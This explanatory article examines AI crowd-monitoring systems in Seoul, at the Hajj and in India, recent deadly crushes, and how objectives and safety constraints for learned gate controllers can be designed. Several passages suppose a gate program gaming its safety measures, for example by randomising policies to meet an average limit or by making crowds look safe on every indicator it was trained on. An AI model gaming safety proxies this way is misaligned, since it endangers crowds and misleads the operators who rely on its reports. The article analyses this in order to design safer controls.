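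Recordings of real crowds can show where a simulator is wrong. At the 2022 Festival of Lights in Lyon, researchers recorded nearly 7,000 individual paths through crowds of up to 4 people per square metre, according to the review by Chatagnon and colleagues, who hope modellers will use these paths to calibrate their models. Chatagnon has also used motion-capture suits to record how people in the crowd at punk concerts keep their balance when others bump into them. These recordings can't show what a fatal crush looks like, but the makers of a simulator could check whether their simulated people stumble roughly as often as a concert audience does.

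## What do AI crowd systems in use measure, and who acts on the alarm?

Most large crowd-monitoring systems in use estimate the number of people from video and warn staff when an area looks too full. Staff then decide how to respond. These systems are much simpler than a program that learns to set gates in a simulator, and their value depends on how well they count and what staff do after the alarm.

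### Itaewon, 2022

On 29 October 2022, during Halloween weekend, a crush killed 159 people in an alley in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul. The alley was roughly 40 metres long and 3 to 4 metres wide. Police transcripts show that people in the area had phoned the emergency line 11 times before the crush, starting at 18:34, more than three and a half hours earlier. The first caller feared that people would be crushed to death. Police sent officers in response to only four of the calls, and nobody closed the alley or made it one-way.

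The Ministry of the Interior and Safety's *｢국가안전시스템 개편｣ 종합대책* (2023), a plan to reform South Korea's safety system, lists failures in managing risk beforehand, in the first response and in cooperation between agencies. Police now give crowd-related calls the highest dispatch level, according to Seoul Shinmun's *경찰, 핼러윈 안전 관리에 7800여명 투입…전국 인파 밀집 우려 28곳 집중 관리* (2026).

The government also invested in automatic detection. Apolitical describes a national system that estimates crowding from mobile-phone masts and began operating at 100 locations in December 2023. Seoul added cameras that count people. *핼러윈 당일 '이태원로 전면 통제'…서울시, 인파 밀집 14곳 집중관리* (Kim, 2026) reports that the city had 1,094 of these cameras by October 2026 and relied mainly on 361 in 14 busy areas for Halloween.

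When the measured density reaches 5 to 6 people per square metre, the software alerts the control rooms of the city, the district, the police and the fire service. Between them, these agencies can close station entrances, run trains through without stopping, close roads to cars to make room for pedestrians, and send text alerts. The Korea Times' *Police to deploy 7,800 personnel nationwide for crowd safety during Halloween* (2026) reports that police officers can also restrict entry to a street. Alerting all four agencies at once should reduce the risk that only one knows about the danger. It could also leave each waiting for another to act, unless they have agreed beforehand who acts first.

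An alarm at 5 is late, given that Johansson and colleagues wanted the average in a large crowd to stay below 4.

Seocho, another Seoul district, has an earlier warning stage. In 2023 The Asia Business Daily reported that its street signs around Gangnam Station show green at up to 2 people per square metre, yellow at 3 to 4 and red at 5 or more. At red, loudspeakers on the camera poles also tell people to spread out. The yellow stage gives staff useful time only if they act when it starts.

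### The Hajj and India

In November 2026, Mohammed bin Fahd al-Hamed, a technology official at Saudi Arabia's interior ministry, said that smart cameras had covered 80 sites during the Hajj, supported by 16 algorithms and 31 data dashboards. Al-Madina's *مؤتمر الحج* (2026) describes the aim as analysing crowd movement and supporting decisions in the field. The sites contain many more than 80 cameras. Arab News' *Saudi AI system enhances Hajj security, management* (2025) put the number at over 5,000 the year before.

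Two platforms process the video. Sawaher estimates crowd density and size, and Baseer monitors crowds at the holy mosques and sends its analysis to field commanders, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Expands Use of AI to Serve Hajj Pilgrims*. Baseer can detect overcrowded places such as the area where pilgrims walk round the Kaaba, the cube-shaped building at the centre of the Grand Mosque. The Ministry of Hajj and Umrah trained more than 600 crowd-management officers and 5,000 group leaders to direct pilgrims on the ground.

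Saudi officials usually describe the goal as smooth movement. That goal would be risky to give a program, but human commanders can still hold people back when the next area is full. Ghazi al-Shahrani, who heads the authority for the two holy mosques, told the same conference that smooth movement had to include the roads leading to the mosques. His remark fits the 2015 crush at Mina, where the danger was on the way to the bridge.

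Pilgrims can also act on the information themselves. In October 2026 Saudi Arabia introduced live crowd indicators for people planning an Umrah, a pilgrimage they can make at any time of year (Al Amir, 2026, *Umrah pilgrims can now check live crowd levels*). The indicators could spread visits over the day, although an hour shown as quiet may attract enough people to make it crowded.

India's railways have a "war room" in New Delhi that monitors 38 stations. *Railways deploy AI-enabled War Room to manage festive rush at 38 stations* (Thakur, 2026) reports about 700 AI-enabled cameras, and holding areas at 20 stations where passengers can wait for their trains. Officials use the software to view platforms and footbridges, zoom in on a camera, and type questions about what is happening at a particular place, but they still have to know where to look or what to ask.

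Nashik, which will host a huge Hindu bathing festival in 2027, plans to have 5,500 cameras. Its software is meant to detect sudden increases in density, slowing movement and bottlenecks, and alert police, who could limit entry, divert people or open other routes. Sajgure (2026), in *Nashik*, adds that city police have started a pilot and that officials are considering a virtual copy of the site to test crowd scenarios. Tracking both speed and density is sensible because either measure can mislead on its own.

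| System | What it measures | Alarm level (people per m²) | Who receives the alarm | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 2026 | Density from cameras, district totals from phone signals | 5 to 6 | City, district, police and fire control rooms | Skip train stops, close roads and station entrances, send texts |
| Seocho, 2023 | Density from cameras | Yellow at 3, red at 5 | The public and a district control centre | Take another route, or make room |
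| Hajj, 2026 | Density, numbers and movement | Not stated | Field commanders | Direct officers and groups of pilgrims |
| Indian Railways, 2026 | Crowds on live video, train delays | Not stated | Officials in the war room | Use holding areas and extra trains |
| Nashik, planned for 2027 | Density, slowing movement, bottlenecks | Not stated | Police and administrators | Limit entry, divert people, open routes |

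As officials describe them, none of these systems chooses a gate setting or a route. Seocho's comes closest because it runs signs and announcements without a human decision, but it follows a fixed rule and does not learn from the results. Reward hacking is therefore not an immediate concern.

The official accounts list cameras, staff and control rooms. They don't report how often an alarm was correct, how often the software missed a dangerous crowd, or how long staff took to respond.

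### Prayagraj, 2025

The crush at Prayagraj in northern India happened at a festival where police already had such a system. Organisers of the 2025 Kumbh Mela, at which Hindus bathe where the Ganges and Yamuna meet, expected 400 million people over about six weeks. Before the festival, police told Agence France-Presse that they had about 300 cameras on poles and drones. They said a program would estimate crowd density at various entry points, work out the size of the whole crowd from these figures, and raise an alarm if any part became dangerously dense.

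On 29 January, the most important bathing day, officials expected around 100 million people. At about one in the morning, the crowd surged towards the meeting point of the rivers. A festival official said a barrier had broken. The state's chief minister said pilgrims had tried to cross the barricades around a bathing area that organisers had set aside for religious orders.

Some of the victims were asleep on the river bank when other pilgrims trampled them. People who fled ran into a second crush at an exit. They turned back towards the floating bridges, but the authorities had closed them, and another crush followed. Officials with megaphones told new arrivals to bathe elsewhere, but many ignored them. A separate crush a few kilometres away killed seven people, including a three-year-old.

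The authorities at first denied that anyone had died, then confirmed at least 30 deaths that evening. The official total is now 37. The Indian news site Newslaundry counted at least 79 deaths from hospital and police records, and a BBC investigation identified at least 82.

The state government ordered a retired judge to investigate. No inquiry has publicly established whether the software raised an alarm for the river bank, who saw it, or what they did next. It is also unclear whether the people who closed the bridges knew that others would need those bridges to escape. We can't tell from the crush whether detection failed or the response did.

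The police had some warning without any software, because they had been trying to move sleeping pilgrims off the bank before the crowds came. The sleepers would also have made a density alarm's readings hard to interpret. A person lying down takes up about 1.7 by 0.5 metres, or 0.85 square metres, so a bank with one sleeper per square metre has almost no room to walk, yet it would be green on Seocho's scale.

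In August 2026 a judge of the Allahabad High Court found that crowd management in the Indian pilgrimage towns of Mathura and Vrindavan had largely become traffic management. According to ANI's *Allahabad HC Slams Unscientific Crowd Control in Mathura-Vrindavan* (2026), he wrote that people begin to lose individual control at 4 to 5 people per square metre, and recommended that major events have certified crowd-safety experts. By his figures, an alarm set at 5 to 6 people per square metre would sound only after people had started to lose control.

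### Where camera counts go wrong

Older counting software draws a line across the picture and counts the people who cross it. *군중 카운팅* (2026), from the camera maker Hanwha Vision, explains that this works for entry totals but makes it hard to tell how many people are in an area at a given moment. Hanwha's newer software counts heads instead, because in a dense crowd the camera often can't see the rest of the body.

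Heads disappear too, especially from a low camera. Suppose a camera 5 metres above the street looks at somebody 1.7 metres tall who is 20 metres away. The line of sight over that person's head drops by

(5 − 1.7) / 20 = 0.165 metres for every metre behind them

At 2 people per square metre, the next person stands about 71 centimetres behind, and the camera sees the top 12 centimetres of their head if the two are equally tall. At 9 per square metre the gap is 33 centimetres, and only 5 centimetres of head is visible. Anyone more than 5 centimetres shorter than the person in front is hidden completely. (In a real crowd people don't stand in neat lines, so the camera sees some of them through gaps.)

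Undercounting delays the alarm. If the software misses one head in five, an alarm set at 5 people per square metre goes off only when the density reaches 6.25. The researchers at Mina and Pamplona kept their counting errors to about 5%, but they filmed from high up and analysed the video afterwards.

Tests on photographs give larger errors. *Point-Query Quadtree for Crowd Counting, Localization, and More* (2023) introduced one of the most accurate counting programs of its time. On a standard set of photographs averaging about 500 people each, its counts were off by an average of 49 people, or roughly a tenth. The root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, was 79, so the errors on some photographs were much larger than average. Newer programs may do better, but a low average error over many photographs is weak evidence that a program will count accurately from one badly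 placed camera in an alley.

Darkness makes counting harder, and the crushes at Itaewon and Prayagraj both happened at night. Thermal cameras help because they detect body heat. Al Arabiya English's *How Saudi Arabia is using AI to transform the Hajj experience* (2026) lists thermal imaging among the tools in use at the Hajj. But when people are pressed together, their heat can merge into one patch, so a thermal camera may show that a place is full but not how many people are in it.

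Even a perfect count can hide a crush if the area is too large. Suppose a camera covers 100 square metres. Ten of them, next to a barrier, hold 9 people each, and the other 90 hold 2 each. The average is

(10 × 9 + 90 × 2) / 100 = 2.7 people per square metre

which is just below Seocho's yellow level of 3 and far below the level of 5 at which Seoul's control rooms get an alarm.

Phone data cover far larger areas. On Halloween 2026, Seoul estimated that 30,000 to 32,000 people were in Itaewon at 10 pm, according to The Korea Times' *Up to 125,000 gather in Seoul's Hongdae area on Halloween* (2026). An alley of 140 square metres, about the size of the one where people died in 2022, holds 840 more people if its density rises from 3 to 9 people per square metre. That increase is less than half the 2,000-person range in the city's estimate. If the additional people all come from neighbouring streets,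 the district total doesn't change.

Phone data can still show early in the evening that an unusually large crowd is coming, but finding the dangerous alley takes a camera or a person who can see into it. *A Study on the Density Analysis of Multi-objects Using Drone Imaging* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposes drones for places that fixed cameras can't cover, and Seoul used drones over some of its nightlife districts in 2026.

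### From alarm to relief

An alarm helps nobody until fewer people reach the dangerous place. None of the systems described above comes with published response times, so the times in this table are assumptions for a gate 150 metres from the crowd:

| Step | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| The software measures density over several frames and raises the alarm | 20 seconds |
| An operator notices it and checks the picture | 60 seconds |
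| Somebody with authority decides to close the gate | 60 seconds |
| The order reaches the staff at the gate | 20 seconds |
| The staff close it | 60 seconds |
| People already past the gate walk the 150 metres at 0.75 metres per second | 200 seconds |
| Total | 420 seconds, or 7 minutes |

For all seven minutes, people keep arriving at the crowd as if nothing had happened. The density at the end is

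density at the alarm + increase per minute × 7

In Pamplona, density rose by about 0.07 people per square metre each minute, so in the seven minutes after an alarm at 5 it would have risen to about 5.5. If density rises by 0.3 a minute, it reaches 7.1 in the same time, and staff who want to keep it below 5 need an alarm at 2.9. On the 20-metre approach described earlier, density rose by 1.2 a minute, which would add 8.4 people per square metre in seven minutes, so no density alarm could protect that approach. Staff there would have to act on the difference between the numbers of people going in and coming out, before the approach looked full.

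Better software shortens only the start of this chain. Smart City Korea's brochure *지능형 선별 관제 시스템* (2023) claims that automatic detection is up to 600 times faster than watching by eye. Suppose an operator would take ten minutes to notice a problem and the software takes one second. The remaining steps still take 400 seconds, so the total falls from 1,000 seconds to 401. Relief comes about two and a half times sooner, which is a real gain but much smaller than the speedup in detection.

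At Mina, crowd pressure rose about ten minutes before people began to fall. If it had taken seven minutes to get from alarm to action, the crowd would have had three minutes to thin out. The half-hour warning from the oscillations in Pamplona would leave more time, but it would also produce frequent false alarms.

False alarms slow the second step. If 361 cameras each take one reading a minute for six hours, they produce about 130,000 readings. If just one reading in 10,000 is wrongly high, operators get 13 false alarms in an evening, and they will probably take longer to check the next one. Raising the alarm level would reduce false alarms but delay real ones.

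The quickest improvement may be to let gate staff close the gate without asking permission. This cuts a minute or more from the response and requires no software changes. Staff will occasionally close a gate for no good reason, and managers have to accept that in advance.

### How much credit do the systems deserve?

Operators have a good case for automatic monitoring. The Korean brochure gives 50 cameras as a suitable number for one person to watch, which means a full round takes five minutes at six seconds per camera. At that ratio, Nashik's 5,500 cameras would need 110 people watching at once. Software processes every feed continuously and doesn't depend on the experience of the person on duty. It can also give different agencies a shared view of the crowd, which the officers outside Gate C at Hillsborough badly needed.

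It is much harder to show that the systems have prevented a crush. Bernama's *AI-powered Baseer Platform* (2025), a Saudi Press Agency text, says Baseer helped reduce congestion at peak times, but gives no figures. The claim may well be true, but without a comparison, readers can't separate the effect of the software from that of permits, better routes and thousands of trained staff.

Halloween 2026 in Seoul has the same problem. Up to 125,000 people gathered in Hongdae, where signs showed the street as very crowded. Kim (2026) reported in *'핼러윈' 홍대 12만·이태원 2만 인파⋯경찰 7800명 투입* that fences kept them moving in one direction and that the crowd was fairly orderly early in the evening. Police deployed about 7,800 people nationwide. Jhoo (2026) reported in *Yongsan to deploy 2,550 personnel in Itaewon* that the district office planned for 2,550 staff over ten days and a four-stage congestion index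 in Itaewon. Visitors also remembered the 2022 crush and may have been more careful.

Four Halloweens without a repeat are weak evidence that the cameras work. If the risk had stayed at 50% a year, there would be a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of four safe years in a row. Itaewon also held Halloween parties without the cameras for years before 2022, and none led to a disaster on this scale.

Operators could produce better evidence by publishing a log of their alarms. Each entry would give the time, the density, what staff did and when, and the density ten minutes later. To judge whether a response worked, readers would need to compare it with cases where crowds were equally dense but nobody responded, or staff responded several minutes later. Alarms go off when crowds are near their peak, and many crowds thin out from there anyway.

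## How can an objective make rare crushes count?

When an alarm goes off, staff can weigh a longer queue against a danger none of them has ever seen. A program that sets the gates needs that trade-off in numbers beforehand. Suppose an engineer has to choose between two policies (rules for setting the gates based on observations of the crowd) for an event with 100,000 visitors. The faster policy saves each visitor 2 minutes but raises the chance of a crush that kills 50 people from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. At a venue with 100 such events a year, that means an average of one crush every hundred years instead of one every thousand.

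An objective that counts only delay favours the faster policy. Experience would probably not correct this, because several hundred events would most likely pass without a death under either policy.

### Putting a price on a death

The engineer can add deaths to the objective at a fixed price, so that the program minimises

expected delay + price × expected deaths

Delay is in person-minutes, so the price is the number of person-minutes that count as much as one death. The faster policy saves 100,000 × 2 = 200,000 person-minutes. It adds 50 × (1/10,000 − 1/100,000) = 0.0045 expected deaths. The two policies therefore score the same at a price of

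200,000 / 0.0045 ≈ 44 million person-minutes per death

and at any lower price the faster one wins.

Forty-four million minutes is about 84 years. An engineer who counted a death as the time the victim would otherwise have lived, say 40 years or 21 million minutes, would approve the faster policy. But this treats a minute in a queue as equal to a minute of life, which few people would accept.

Even a well-chosen penalty may not work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on training programs by trial and error, warns that penalties rarely guarantee safety. According to the text, a program that loses 100 points for a collision may still collide if the expected reward elsewhere is larger, or if its estimates are wrong in situations unlike those it trained on. For crowds, the probability of a crush is at least as uncertain as the right penalty. If the faster policy's true risk were 1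 in 1,000, the break-even penalty would be about 4 million person-minutes, and the engineer who used the 40-year penalty would have approved the policy by mistake.

### Averaging only the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. At the 95% level,

CVaR = average loss over the worst 5% of events

Suppose the loss is the same weighted sum of delay and deaths as before, and that delays don't vary from one event to the next. Only a crush then makes an event unusually bad, so every crush falls in the worst 5% of events. Among those events, 1 in 500 has a crush under the faster policy, or 0.1 expected deaths per event. Under the slower policy, 1 in 5,000 has a crush, or 0.01 expected deaths. The slower policy still adds 200,000 person-minutes of delay, so the break-even value of a death is 200,000 / 0.09, or about 2.2 million person-minutes.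 This is a little over four years, a twentieth of the earlier figure. The engineer who valued a death at 40 years of delay would now reject the faster policy.

Narrowing the tail makes CVaR more cautious only up to a point. With the worst 1 in 10,000 events, the break-even weight on a death falls to about 4,400 person-minutes, or three days. But with the worst 1 in 100,000, the tail consists entirely of crushes, whether the risk of a crush is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Both policies then average 50 deaths in the tail, and the faster one wins at any weight because its delays are shorter.

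Training on CVaR also wastes most of the simulated evenings, because the usual methods learn only from the worst runs and discard the rest (*Return Capping*, 2025). Out of 10,000 simulated evenings under the faster policy, a program trained at the 95% level would learn from 500, and on average one of those would contain a crush.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, get round the shortage by extrapolating. They fit a curve to all losses above a high threshold and use it to estimate the losses further out. In the simplest version,

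CVaR ≈ threshold + average excess × [1 + ln(share above threshold / share in the tail)]

If peak density exceeds 3 people per square metre on 5% of evenings, and by an average of 0.3 on those evenings, the estimated average peak for the worst 1 in 10,000 evenings is 3 + 0.3 × (1 + ln 500), or about 5.2. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained programs in this way to protect a financial position. These programs lost less in extreme markets than programs trained on ordinary CVaR, and behaved similarly in normal ones. The method may suit crowds less well, because it assumes that the worst evenings continue the pattern of the bad ones, whereas density in a crowd rises faster once outflow collapses.

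CVaR also protects only against the loss the engineer defines. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) compares programs that defend a simulated computer network. Of three trained without constraints, the one with the best CVaR, measured as the average score in its worst 10% of runs, also had the highest rate of catastrophic episodes, at 3.5% compared with 1.5% and 1.0% for the other two. A version of that program with a limit on operating costs had no catastrophic episodes, although its CVaR was much worse.

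Evacuation planners have tried the approach on cars. Hammerl, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Evacuation Control in Large Urban Networks with Stochastic Demand*, simulated a flood on Amager, a low-lying island in Copenhagen with about 226,000 residents. Their program minimises

expected delay + β × average value at risk of delay

where average value at risk is another name for CVaR and β sets how much the tail matters. Under its rule, residents who live close to a bridge leave at once, and everyone else waits for a single release time. The study reports that this reduces queueing by 27% on average compared with letting everybody leave immediately.

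The release time depended heavily on how much of the tail the program was optimized for. The wait was 14 minutes 16 seconds for the worst 20% of cases, but 9 minutes 25 seconds for the worst 1%. Hammerl and colleagues explain that extreme cases involve more cars, so holding them back adds more delay. Focusing on more extreme cases therefore led the program to release people sooner. This follows from a loss that consists of delay, but releasing a crowd sooner could be the opposite of cautious.

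The size of the benefit is also hard to interpret. The model treats the island as a circle, which puts everyone within about 10 kilometres of the nearest bridge. Every cut-off distance in the study is slightly longer than that, so it is unclear whom the rule would hold back.

### Limiting harm instead of pricing it

An engineer who doesn't want to trade deaths against minutes can set a limit on harm and let the program save time only within it. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, a constrained decision process:

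maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ κ

Suppose the limit κ (kappa) is 0.001 expected deaths per event. The slower policy has 0.0005 and passes, while the faster one has 0.005 and fails, however much time it saves.

However, half of the allowance is unused, so a program that may switch between the policies at random can use the faster one at one event in nine and still average exactly 0.001. It would meet the constraint while taking the forbidden risk about eleven times a year.

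A constraint on deaths is as useless as a penalty for them if the simulator can't produce a crush. The constraint should therefore apply to something that happens fairly often, such as minutes spent above a density limit.

Suppose the engineer allows an average of one such minute per evening. A policy with none on 99 evenings and 100 minutes on the next one complies. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, give this as the reason for a stricter form, the chance constraint:

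probability(total cost ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

Here d is the limit for one evening, in minutes, and δ (delta) is the share of evenings that may exceed it. If d is 5 minutes and δ is 0.5%, the policy with one terrible evening in 100 fails.

A chance constraint also has a weakness, because it counts every violation equally. An evening with 6 minutes above the limit counts the same as one with 100. Once the crowd has been above the limit for more than the allowed 5 minutes, a program with no other safety term gains nothing by clearing the crowd.

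Lu and Yi also worked out how much data a program needs to show that it satisfies such a constraint. In the worst case, part of the requirement grows with 1 / margin², where the margin is the gap between the allowed and the actual violation rate. If violations are allowed on 5% of evenings, certifying a policy with violations on 4% takes about four times as much data as certifying one with violations on 3%. When their algorithm can't certify any policy, it returns "unresolved" instead of its best guess, and a gate program should be able to do the same.

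### When should the gate close?

A hard limit applies to the crowd at every moment, with no averaging over evenings. Suppose a hall has an area of A square metres and must never hold more than ρmax people per square metre. It has room for ρmax × A people. It now holds N, with Jin people a second coming through the gate and Jout leaving. (These are totals for the whole gate and exit, not flows per metre of width.)

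Closing the gate takes time. If T seconds pass between the decision and the moment the last person gets in, the hall will end up with

N + (Jin − Jout) × T

people. To keep this within ρmax × A, the controller has to close the gate when

N ≥ ρmax × A − (Jin − Jout) × T

A hall of 400 square metres with a limit of 3 people per square metre can hold 1,200. Suppose 8 people enter and 3 leave each second, and the gate takes 60 seconds to close. The hall gains 5 × 60 = 300 people in that time, so the gate has to start closing at 900. The density is then only 2.25 people per square metre, and visitors may well wonder why staff are stopping them.

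The threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Close the gate when the count reaches |
|---|---|
| None | 900 |
| Closing takes 120 seconds | 600 |
| Nobody can leave, because the exit is blocked | 720 |
| The software misses one head in five | 720 on the display (900 in reality) |
| Closing takes 420 seconds | Below zero |

The last row uses the seven-minute response time estimated for a distant gate. Even an empty hall would overfill before that gate took effect, so no threshold is safe at this rate of entry. Staff would have to limit net entry to 1,200 / 420, or about 2.9, people a second.

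Since an exit can clog without warning, the controller should use the lowest plausible outflow. If it closes at 900 people and the exit then clogs, the crowd reaches 900 + 8 × 60 = 1,380 people, or 3.45 per square metre. If more people are leaving than arriving, the formula gives a threshold above 1,200, and the engineer should cap it at 1,200.

The gate also needs a lower threshold for reopening. *PedNStream* (Mai, Duives and Hoogendoorn, 2026) describes a simple controller that narrows a gate by a fixed step whenever density is above a threshold and widens it otherwise. The paper calls this controller "oscillation-prone" near the threshold, since a few people arriving or leaving are enough to switch it between narrowing and widening.

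### The gate rule as a barrier function

Control engineers use a general version of this rule, called a control barrier function. They define a quantity h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. Here h is the number of free places, ρmax × A − N. The controller may use up free places, but more and more slowly as they run out:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

In the hall, the free places shrink by Jin − Jout a second, so the condition becomes

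Jin − Jout ≤ α × (ρmax × A − N)

If α is 1/T, this is the gate rule rearranged. *Constrained Control of PDE Traffic Flow via Spatial Control Barrier Functions* (2025) calls a set of states "forward invariant" if a system never leaves it once inside. The condition guarantees this if the controller's actions take effect at once.

A barrier function can narrow the gate gradually, whereas the gate rule shuts it. With α at 1/60, the hall may gain up to 5 people a second when it holds 900, 2.5 when it holds 1,050 and none when it holds 1,200, at which point the gate admits only as many people as leave. The queue outside keeps moving, which may make people more patient.

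But the gradual version fails if it ignores the delay. Suppose each order to the gate takes 60 seconds to take effect. When the count passes 900, the hall keeps gaining 5 people a second for another minute and reaches 1,200. The orders sent during that minute then take effect in turn. The controller based them on counts below 1,200, so they let in another 150 people. The hall peaks at 1,350 people, or 3.4 per square metre.

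To account for the delay, the controller can apply the condition to the number of people who will be in the hall when its order takes effect, as *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) describes. The controller records the orders it has already sent and calculates how many people they will let in. If the prediction is wrong, the method guarantees only a looser limit than intended, so *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) adds a margin for prediction error to the condition. In a hall, most of that error would come from predicting how many people leave.

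### Tests on swarms, cars and streets

Researchers have tested hard limits on density mainly with simulated robots and vehicles. In *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2024) trained a program to steer a very large swarm. Mean-field methods track the share of the swarm in each place rather than each individual, so the amount of computation doesn't grow with the swarm's size.

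The program maximises

reward + λ × log(h)

where h is the distance from the safety limit. The logarithm falls without bound as h approaches zero, so no finite reward can make up for reaching the limit. The program also keeps a margin for what it hasn't yet learned about how the swarm moves, and the margin shrinks as data accumulate. In the swarm test, this limit held at every step, while a penalty for overcrowding did not keep the swarm within it. In another test, the program spread a taxi-like fleet across Shenzhen and again stayed within its limit.

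The safety measure in both tests was entropy, which is highest when everyone is spread evenly. It is a poor guide to how crowded the worst spot is. If a site has 100 equal zones, with a tenth of the people in one zone and the rest spread evenly over the other 99, the crowded zone has ten times the average density. Yet entropy is still 97% of its maximum, which would meet even the strictest limit in the swarm test, 95%.

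*Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control* (2026) instead limits the density at every point. In its example, the controller slows and spreads a swarm before a restricted stretch, then lets it gather again. The controller sets the swarm's velocity everywhere, which stewards cannot do with people. Closing a gate is less direct, because it changes the density further on only after people have walked there. *Higher-Order Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the method to controls that affect the limited quantity only indirectly.

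*Real-Time In-Domain Congestion Control for the LWR Traffic Model* (Zhu, Block and Stockar, 2026) used variable speed limits to cap density on a simulated 400-metre road with a slip road. The cap was 60 vehicles per kilometre, the density at which flow is highest. Without control, a jam formed and spread backwards. The cap prevented this and reduced total delay by nearly 3%.

However, Zhu and colleagues didn't know in advance how many cars would join from the slip road. To make sure that the program always had a solution, they let it exceed the safety condition, which turns the hard limit back into a penalty, though one with a high weight. A crowd program might need the same exception, but it should alert staff each time it exceeds the limit, since the breach wouldn't show in a log that records only the total score.

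The tests closest to crowd control used gates in a simulated Delft. Mai and colleagues placed seven of them around a busy part of the city centre during a festival with two peaks in attendance. One controller was the fixed-step rule. The other opened each gate according to its "pressure":

pressure = density before the gate − density beyond it

Both controllers improved conditions on the one path the researchers examined. The fixed-step rule gave the highest flow and the pressure rule the highest walking speed. The researchers compared only these two measures, so the test doesn't show whether either controller prevented dangerous densities. The pressure rule has the advantage of accounting for the queue, but it compares the two sides without setting a limit for either. With 6 people per square metre in the street and 4 in the hall, it would open the gate further.

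### The lowest of four capacities

British sports grounds already work with several limits at once. The Sports Grounds Safety Authority (SGSA) publishes a guide to calculating how many people a ground can safely hold, known as the Green Guide. As SGSA's *Calculating safe capacity* explains, an assessor works out four capacities for each section of a ground and takes the lowest. SGSA's *Worked Example A* (2018) does this for an imaginary football ground. These are the figures for its South Terrace, where spectators stand:

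| Capacity | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | 408 m² × 4.7 per m² | 1,917 |
| Entry in one hour | 2 turnstiles × 660 | 1,320 |
| Normal exit | 3 m of gate × 66 per metre per minute × 8 minutes | 1,584 |
| Emergency exit | 3 m of gate × 66 per metre per minute × 6 minutes | 1,188 |

The terrace may therefore admit 1,188 people, or 2.9 per square metre of viewing area. A third turnstile would raise the entry capacity to 1,980, but the limit would stay at 1,188. A score that averaged the four figures would be 1,502, which is 314 more people than could get out in time in an emergency.

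The individual calculations also use the narrowest part of each route. Four passages with a total width of 4.8 metres lead off the terrace, but they end at two gates that total 3 metres, so only 3 metres count. One standing area on the ground's North Terrace is 3.1 metres deep, but the assessor counts only 1.8 metres because of the slope and the strength of the crush barriers. Assessors can also lower the holding capacity of a section if it is in poor condition or badly managed.

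SGSA says that "in no circumstances" should a ground admit more people than its final capacity. To raise that limit, managers must improve the ground or the way they run it, then have it reassessed. A program can't do either during a match, so it can't use a better score elsewhere to justify admitting more people.

The method sets a total for each section before the event, so it can't show that people have bunched up in one corner. A controller needs live measurements to detect that.

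### A density limit is a proxy too

No density limit cleanly separates safe crowds from dangerous ones. A program that saves time within a limit will also tend to keep the crowd at or just below it, where counting errors matter most.

Several independent indicators make this less risky. An operator could use a camera that estimates density, a pair of counters that compare the numbers entering and leaving, and a steward who can see faces at the front. Any one of them should be enough to stop entry. If each misses one dangerous crowd in ten and their errors are unrelated, all three miss only one in 1,000. If all three readings come from the same camera, an umbrella blocking its view can make them all fail, and they may still miss one in ten.

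Using three indicators causes more false alarms than using one. If each gives a false alarm in 1% of readings, at least one of the three will do so in about 3%. An engineer should also keep one indicator out of the program's training. A program trained on all three may produce crowds that look safe on every indicator but aren't, and the engineer would have no separate indicator left to reveal the mistake.

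### Room for the people who have to wait

Stopping the inflow can endanger the people queuing, as holding people back has done before. In one of Mai and colleagues' simulations, narrowing a gate to half a metre filled the street in front of it with people, and then two more streets behind. The queue cleared only after the gate reopened.

The operator can extend the gate rule to the queue. Once the hall in the example is full, it admits 3 people a second, and the other 5 who arrive each second have to wait. If the operator has reserved a holding area of 300 square metres, with the same limit of 3 people per square metre, its 900 places fill in three minutes. If stopping people further up the road also takes 60 seconds, staff have to give that order after two minutes, when the holding area contains 600 people. To get through a ten-minute peak without turning anyone back, the operator would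 need 3,000 places, or 1,000 square metres.

This area has to be empty when the event starts, so it can't hold food stalls or parked cars. It needs a way out for people who give up, and its own count of the people inside.

With limits on both the hall and the queue, the program may run out of safe settings. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study how safety conditions can conflict with each other or with what the controls can do, and derive tests that show in advance when a solution exists. The test is simple for the hall and its holding area, because the gate decides only which side people wait on and the total grows by 5 people a second regardless. With 2,100 places and 1,500 people present, staff have two minutes to slow the arrivals.

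Controllers at different gates also have to share information. *Fundamental elements in the development of effective crowd control strategies* (2025) describes two switches that each direct people between lanes. If the switches respond only to the traffic arriving at them, each may send people into the other's lane to avoid congestion. The best result requires knowing the state of the whole system.

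### When speed is the right goal

In a fire, every minute inside adds to the danger, so a density limit that slows people leaving could kill them. To avoid this, the program could switch to minimising evacuation time. The Green Guide deals with most of the problem earlier, by limiting how many people can be inside when a fire starts.

Its emergency exit time is 8 minutes if the fire risk along the route is low and 2.5 minutes if it is high. The South Terrace gets 6 minutes because there are catering outlets on the way out. If the risk were high, the terrace could admit only 3 × 66 × 2.5 = 495 people. The hall in the gate example lets out 3 people a second, so 1,080 people can leave in 6 minutes but only 450 in 2.5 minutes. The hall's limit of 1,200 would be too high in both cases, which an engineer who considered only density would have missed.

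Once a fire has started, the entrance should close, which makes the evacuation both faster and safer. How much pushing to accept at a crowded exit depends on how quickly the fire is spreading, which a crowd camera can't measure. Staff or a confirmed fire alarm should therefore trigger the switch. A program that announced an evacuation on weak evidence could start the kind of rush that the loudspeaker warning in Kolkata may have caused.

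### Who sets the number, and who closes the gate?

Each design leaves somebody with a number to choose, and that choice can decide the outcome before the program has seen a crowd. For the two policies at the start, it works out like this:

| Design | Number to choose | The faster policy is acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
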